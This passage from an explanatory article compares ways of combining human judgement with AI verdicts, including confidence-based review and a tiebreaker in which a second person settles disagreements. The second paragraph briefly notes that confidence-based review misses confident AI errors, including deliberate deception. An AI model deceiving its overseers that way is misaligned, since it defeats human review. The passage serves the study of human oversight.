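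With the quotations, the combined system reached 91.3% accuracy. Practice may explain some of that improvement, because the researchers opened this round to people who had already taken part. In a later round, practised raters were right 82.7% of the time without any help, and the quotations no longer made a detectable difference. Seeing the AI's full output, including its verdict and confidence, now made them less accurate.

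This arrangement also leaves most of the AI's mistakes unchecked. The published percentages imply that the AI was wrong about 125 of the 1,638 sentences that people never reviewed, which is about three quarters of the errors that remained at 91.3%. Dividing the work by confidence can catch mistakes the AI is unsure about, but not ones it makes confidently, which would include any deliberate deception.

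### A second person to settle disagreements

*Beyond AI advice* (Berger, Analytis and colleagues, 2026) proposes having a person judge every case before learning what the AI decided. If the two agree, their answer stands. If they disagree, a second person, who also hasn't seen the AI's answer, decides.

Berger and colleagues used ten existing datasets, including skin cancer diagnoses, judgements of news headlines and predictions of reoffending, to work out how the tiebreaker would have performed with every possible pair of people. They compared this with what people had decided after seeing the AI's advice. The tiebreaker did better in all ten datasets, by between 0.2 and 6.6 percentage points, and about 4.5 points overall. It needed the second person in 22% to 49% of cases.

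The tiebreaker also beat advice that came with an explanation in 11 of 16 comparisons, and did worse in three. Weaker decision-makers gained the most, improving by 8 points over ordinary advice, while the strongest improved by 2. Berger and colleagues suggest saving senior staff for the second role, since they would then see only disputed cases.

The tiebreaker was 10 points more accurate than ordinary advice when the AI was right and 12 points less accurate when the AI was wrong. The AI was right 77% of the time, so the gains outweighed the losses. At these rates, ordinary advice would do better if the AI were right less than about 53% of the time.

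Berger and colleagues use signal detection theory to explain this. It separates the ability to tell correct advice from incorrect advice from a general readiness to accept advice. The table covers cases where the first person and the AI disagreed.

| Who decided | Sided with the AI when it was right | Sided with the AI when it was wrong |
|---|---|---|
| The same person, after seeing the AI's advice | 34% | 20% |
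| A second person, without seeing it | 71% | 53% |

The theory measures how well someone can tell good from bad with d′ = z(first column) − z(second column), where z converts a percentage into standard deviations on a normal curve. Someone who can't tell them apart scores 0. People who saw the advice score 0.43, and the second person scores 0.48, which is hardly any better.

Berger and colleagues attribute the weakness of ordinary advice to people's difficulty telling good advice from bad and their reluctance to take advice. These averages suggest that the tiebreaker mainly reduces the reluctance. The second person sides with the AI far more often, which helps because the AI is right in about 21 of every 34 disagreements. A rough calculation from the same averages puts accuracy with the tiebreaker at about 77%, no better than accepting every AI decision, though individual datasets differ.

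The tiebreaker could do much better than the AI if people and the AI made different mistakes. If each person is right with probability p, the AI with probability a, and all of them err independently, then:

accuracy = pa + p²(1 − a) + p(1 − p)a

The three terms cover the cases where the first person and the AI are both right, where only the first person is right and the second person agrees, and where only the AI is right and the second person agrees. The ten people who researched Recchia's questions without the AI were right 73% of the time, and GPT-4 was right 75% of the time. If their errors were independent, the tiebreaker would get 83% of the questions right, compared with 74% for people who saw GPT-4's answer first. It would need a second researcher for 39% of the questions. The true accuracy would probably be lower, since questions that are hard for GPT-4 are often hard for people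 too.

The rule also depends on people being able to do the task themselves. The tiebreaker lost three comparisons, all on spotting fake hotel reviews, where people were right 51% of the time and the AI 87%. When people are that close to guessing, the formula gives an accuracy of 69%, while accepting every AI verdict would give 87%.
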